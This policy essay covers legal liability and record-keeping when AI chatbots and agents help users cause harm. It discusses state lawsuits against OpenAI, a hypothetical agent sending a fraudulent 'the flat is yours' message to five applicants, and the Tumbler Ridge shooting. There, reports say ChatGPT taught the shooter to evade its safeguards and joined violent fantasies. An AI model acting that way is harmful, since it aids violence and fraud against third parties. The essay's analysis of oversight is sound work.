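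The rules on misuse are open to interpretation in more serious cases. Manufacturers must allow for misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration, and a planned shooting is very different from that. But the test also depends on what safety the public can expect, and people might reasonably expect a chatbot to stop helping someone who has revealed a plan to kill. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so an agent's autonomy does not excuse the manufacturer in Europe either.

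The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own rules still govern negligence claims.

### Which claims do American plaintiffs choose?

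After *Taamneh*, it is hard to sue a general-purpose service as an accomplice, so plaintiffs have good reason to choose claims that don't require intent. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, separately from its criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts:

| Florida's claims | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices (four counts) | None for a violation, but civil penalties require that the company knew or should have known |
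| Negligence | None, only a lack of reasonable care |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard for people's safety |
| Defective design and failure to warn (two counts) | None under strict liability, though Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Knowing that a statement was false and intending people to rely on it |
| Public nuisance | Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known |

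Only the fraud count clearly requires intent, and it concerns OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, not the chatbot's answers to a gunman. Even for that count, Florida alleges that the company knew "or should have known" the claim was false, and "should have known" would not normally be enough for fraud. Florida law also has an unusual definition of "willful" that includes a company that merely should have known its conduct was unfair. Such a company may have to pay up to $10,000 per violation.

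Florida's design count fits a model that introduces a harmful idea better than a model that helps a user who already has one. Florida argues that ordinary consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to suggest violence "proactively", but in the published messages from the Florida State University case, the suspect asked the questions and ChatGPT answered them. Florida's proposed alternative designs are also vague. One is to remove the features that cause harm, and another, to listen to the company's own scientists, is advice rather than a design.

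Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, likewise reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws.

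California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had developed advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (ABC 10 News San Diego, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Oregon has also sued OpenAI over child safety, Engadget reported on 17 November (*Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

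Deception claims spare the state from arguing about who caused a user's crime, because the violation is complete when a company misleads people in advertising its product, before any user commits a crime. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* compares this approach to the opioid cases, in which drug companies were liable for how they marketed and distributed their products and for failing to warn of known risks. But a ruling that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety would do little to establish who was responsible for a particular harmful plan.

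Private plaintiffs have sometimes added claims that sound more like criminal charges. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven suits combined negligence and product liability with assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Assisted suicide usually requires deliberate help, so that claim again raises the problem of proving a company's intent. The plaintiffs could win on the other claims without proving intent.

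### Is a chatbot's answer a product or speech?

American courts have traditionally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and an appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. If courts treat a chatbot's answer like the text of that book, a product liability claim over its content could fail, and the First Amendment might protect the answer as speech.

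Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. The speech argument has come up again in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

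Under Conway's distinction, the sentence "the flat is yours" in the flat case looks like content, while letting an agent send it to five strangers without checking looks like design. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. That defence is weak for a joint plan, because the law doesn't protect a company that helped to develop the content, even in part.

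### How could a court divide the damages?

Suppose a court did let four applicants recover £3,200 from both the user and the developer, and found the user 70% at fault. The user's share would be £2,240 and the developer's £960. The court should not take these percentages from a CoTrace score, which doesn't measure fault.

Who pays depends on local rules. In England, each applicant could generally collect the full £800 from either defendant, and whichever paid could then claim a contribution from the other. If the user has spent the money, the applicants can still collect from the developer, who is left to pay the user's share. The EU directive has a similar effect in the cases it covers, because a third party's actions do not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person.

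Florida generally makes each careless defendant pay only its own share of the damages, with an exception for cases involving deliberate wrongdoing. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's Supreme Court did not let the businesses responsible for security in a Walmart car park reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to a gunman who had shot a man there. Under that rule, the developer would owe £960 if the flat user had been careless, but could owe the full £3,200 if the user had meant to commit fraud. The developer might therefore argue that the user had honestly misread the schedule, while a prosecutor used the same transcript to argue that the user had understood every row.

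## What records and oversight would make attribution possible?

The flat transcript doesn't show whether the user understood the schedule, but the company that runs the agent could collect some of the missing evidence, because it decides what the software logs and what the software asks users before acting. Those records would also expose many people who have done nothing wrong, and whoever holds the records must decide when to call the police.

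### What an investigator would need

To reconstruct the flat plan, an investigator would need five kinds of record. Systems differ, but most chatbots and agents record only some of this:

| Record | What systems usually keep | What a dishonest user could hide or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies, in order | The whole chat, until the user deletes it or the company's retention period ends | Plan the fraud in one chat, delete it, and ask innocent-looking questions in another |
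| Who first stated each requirement | Nothing directly, so someone must infer it from the chat with a tool such as CoTrace | Hint until the model states the incriminating part |
| What the user approved | "Use it", or a click, and the time | Approve within seconds, then claim not to have read the message |
| Which account and model version acted | Both, in the company's logs, but often not in the user's copy | Use someone else's account |
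| What each action did | The agent's instructions to other software, and sometimes the results | Copy the message and send it by hand |

The agent's log might show that it sent five messages, but the applicants' phones would show whether they arrived, and only a bank could confirm that a £4,000 payment followed. The investigator would have to match these records, which would be easier if they shared a reference number.

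A user could also edit a saved transcript before handing it over. Software can make edits detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the latest entry, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If the user deletes their question about several applicants, every later fingerprint changes. An outside service that holds only the last fingerprint could expose the edit without seeing the chat. This protects against forgery, but a conversation that the user staged from the beginning would still pass the check.

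### Marking where each aim came from

Ram and colleagues sort the aims that systems act on into user-authored, system-authored and co-authored, and find that systems rarely track who contributed what to a co-authored aim. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that uses the fill status of each part of an aim to record which party supplied it. Ram and colleagues also suggest letting users mark an aim as provisional, or commit to some parts and leave others open. A system could then preview a provisional aim and carry out only a firm one.

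Just before the user typed "use it", such a record might have looked like this:

| Aim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money from the flat | User | Firm |
| Take a deposit | Model | Provisional, since the user had not objected |
| Take deposits from several applicants | Both | Provisional, since the user had only asked about it |
| Tell each applicant that the flat is theirs | Model | Not discussed |

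The last row would help an investigator most. If the agent had refused to act until the user marked that aim as firm, the user would have had to accept the lie separately instead of approving everything with two words.

The source column is less useful. A model that fills it in can name the wrong party, as CoTrace's judge sometimes did. Even an accurate label would not show what the user was thinking, because Ram and colleagues define authorship by who shaped the aim that the system acts on, not by how the user's own attitudes arose. The third row would say "Both" whether the user had planned the fraud for a month or drifted into it. Ram and colleagues also suggest holding whichever party introduced an aim responsible for it, but this would reward users for hinting at an aim instead of stating it.

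### Identifying the agent and its permissions

An applicant who gets a message about the flat can't tell whether a person or an AI agent sent it, or whose agent it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that would show people when they are dealing with an AI agent and could link to details such as the underlying model and the companies involved. An identifier could work like a number plate, which most people can't use to identify the driver but the police can use to trace the car after a crash.

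An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether the user had allowed it to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a delegation record to the systems that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. For the flat, it might work like this:

1. An identity service checks who the user is and issues a digital token for them.
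2. The deployer issues a token for the agent, with details such as its model version.
3. The user authorises a third token, which links the first two and sets limits, such as "message up to ten applicants, accept one deposit, stop on Friday".
4. The messaging and payment services check the tokens before they act, and keep a copy.

With those limits, the payment service would reject the second deposit, and the user would have to raise the limit from one to five. Raising it would be much better evidence of understanding than "use it", because someone who thought the five rows were viewings would have no reason to raise a limit on deposits.

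A delegation record helps an investigator less if the permission in it is vague. Permission to "manage my lettings", for example, would cover taking one deposit or five, so it would not show which the user intended. A thief with the user's password could also authorise the agent. The system also fails if services accept messages without a token, or if the user pastes the model's text into an ordinary email.

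### A checkpoint before "use it"

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints." An institution would identify the decisions that matter most, and someone would have to be able to explain each one, endorse it, answer challenges to it and take responsibility for correcting it. Ye's examples include a reviewer's final recommendation on a scientific paper and the factual framing of a news story. Checkpoints can be less intrusive than logging every prompt.

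Before it messaged anyone, the flat agent could ask the user, by name, to answer three questions in their own words:

- How many flats are available?
- How many people will hear that the flat is theirs?
- What will happen to the money of those who don't get it?

A user who thought the schedule listed viewings would probably be baffled by the third question, and the agent would stop. A user who answered "one", "five" and "I keep it" would have come close to confessing. A careful fraudster would lie, perhaps by claiming to have five flats or promising refunds. But an investigator can check who owns a flat and whether the money was still in the account, and a user who had told such a lie could hardly claim to have misread the schedule.

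The value of a checkpoint as evidence depends on how differently users who understood the scheme and users who misread it would respond. Suppose that 80% of those who understood would answer "one" and "five" and continue, but only 5% of those who misread it would. Those answers are 16 times as likely to come from someone who understood, so they would raise a 50% chance that the user understood to 94%. If the agent instead showed only a button marked "I have read and approve this plan", perhaps 98% of those who understood and 95% of those who didn't would press it. A click would then raise the 50% chance only to 51%. These figures are invented, but people do approve things without reading them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. Participants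 spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, 93% agreed to them, and 98% missed the clause about the child.

An agent that asked for approval before every message would encourage users to approve without reading. It would be better to ask only before serious steps, such as taking money from strangers, and to include questions that users can't answer without reading the plan. Even then, a user could get another chatbot to write the answers.

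### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

All these records would help after a fraud. When the danger is violence, a company may have to act on a chat before anyone has committed a crime. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and staff debated whether to tell the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). Company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

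On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police force, only after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had evaded its ban on her first account by using a second one (paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)).

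Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to them that several months earlier the company had started to revise its criteria for contacting the police. The new criteria allow for dangerous users who may never mention a target, a method or a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the banned account to the police under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

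Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed the criteria and got no answer. The date matters because, if "several months" is accurate, the new criteria probably existed before the shooting, and OpenAI could have caught the case by reviewing old bans. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Sam Altman confirmed on 4 March that the company was now reviewing them, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. BetaKit asked for confirmation, but a spokesperson did not specifically give it, according to *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

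The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the suit seeks damages and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, the suit alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. O'Leary's letter mentions a human review but no disagreement.

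Outsiders have only fragments of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with ChatGPT. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed a journalist who had obtained some of them and reported that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a later report that it also joined in violent fantasies. If so, the model may have helped shape the plan, but selected messages can't show whether the shooter or the model raised an idea first. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give her government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also challenging the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce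 documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### What Canada's bill would require

Premier David Eby called in February for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, The Logic reports. The federal government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons of Canada on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. The bill doesn't require the company to tell the police, although later regulations could add measures for such emergencies.

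Instead, the company would have to publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often it notified them. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued for this general approach in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). Publishing the criteria would let people compare companies and argue about the rules. But the count of notifications would not have included OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to notify anyone. A count of cases that reviewers considered and rejected would be more revealing. The bill would also let employees write to the new regulator about a company's safety measures and ask it to keep their names confidential, which might help staff whose managers had overruled them.

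B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee studying it had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.

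### When should a company tell the police?

The Tumbler Ridge case suggests at least three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent planning | OpenAI's rule in June 2025 | After a ban, the company may never see the plan become imminent |
| Possible imminent violence, even without a stated target, method or time | OpenAI's revised rule | Reviewers must rely more on tone and context |
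| Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Bill C-34, which uses it only to define what companies must disclose | It could cover many people who are venting |

OpenAI may have correctly applied its old rule, which required a threat to be imminent, since the attack was eight months away. But such a rule makes sense only if someone keeps monitoring the user. OpenAI banned her because her chats were worrying, and so gave up its best chance of finding out whether she was getting closer to an attack.

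Lowering the threshold has a cost, because most flags concern innocent people. A simple way to weigh the two kinds of mistake is to report a user if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

A company should report a user when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the user is planning an attack, *B* is the expected benefit of reporting someone who is, and *C* is the harm of reporting someone who isn't. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, and the police would stop one in ten of the attacks a company reported, then *B* is 100 times *C*, and the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of planning an attack. If the police would stop only one in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 9%. No company can measure these quantities precisely, but the right threshold depends on what the police would do with a report, which a company can't settle alone.

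An independent reviewer could make the choice less stark. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic in Ottawa, describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether the police need to know. A company could then use a low threshold for referring chats to the experts, who could use a higher one for contacting the police. This seems better than leaving the decision to a company's leaders, who may have commercial reasons to avoid publicity, but it would also let more people read private chats.

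### What limits would protect honest users?

Reporting rules give companies a reason to read more of their users' chats. An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34 argues that companies facing unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will monitor users more closely and disclose more chats to the police. The bill doesn't require these disclosures, but a company could easily decide that it is safer to report too much than too little. Penalties for careless reports would help offset that incentive.

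Limits on access would help too. Company reviewers could see only the flagged conversation at first and leave a record each time they open another. The police could be required to get a court order for anything further, except when a life is in immediate danger. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, explains that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. A law that forced companies to hand over every chat about violence would probably have difficulty meeting that standard.

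Retention is harder, because deleting a chat can also destroy evidence that would clear someone. The flat user, for example, might have asked a week earlier how to arrange five viewings. Under Bill C-34, a social media platform that blocks content inciting violence must preserve it for a year and then, in most cases, destroy it. This is a sensible model, but the bill's chatbot rules contain no equivalent. A one-year rule for banned chatbot accounts would have covered the eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, while allowing companies to delete ordinary chats much sooner. Users could keep their own copies of ordinary chats, with the fingerprints to prove they had not altered them.

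People may also stop asking honest questions. A landlord should be able to ask whether it is legal to take several deposits, since the answer might prevent a fraud. But such chats have little protection from prosecutors. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Some of those readers were presumably students or people following the news. If the company published a rule that it would never report someone just for asking about the law, some users would be reassured, but others wouldn't trust the company to follow it.

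A novelist whose murder plot alarms a reviewer needs a way to appeal if the company reports them to the police. The company could tell users about a report once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation, show them the messages it relied on, and send the police any correction. An appeal could not undo a visit from armed officers, but it could correct the record. Under Bill C-34, a social media platform that tells a user what it has done about flagged content must not mention a report to the police. That is reasonable during an investigation, but permanent secrecy would make an appeal impossible.

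Some users will move to models that keep no logs, including ones they run on their own computers. Ye describes a milder version of this in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept their use of AI private for fear of looking lazy, and warns that workers may avoid logged systems if the logs count against them. People with criminal plans have a stronger reason to leave, but not all do. Van Rootselaar, for example, used a second account on the service that had banned her. A more careful person could plan the flat fraud on a private model, then open a logged chatbot, ask how to raise money from an empty flat and wait for it to mention a deposit. Every entry in that log would be genuine, but the log would make the user seem to have drifted into the scheme.
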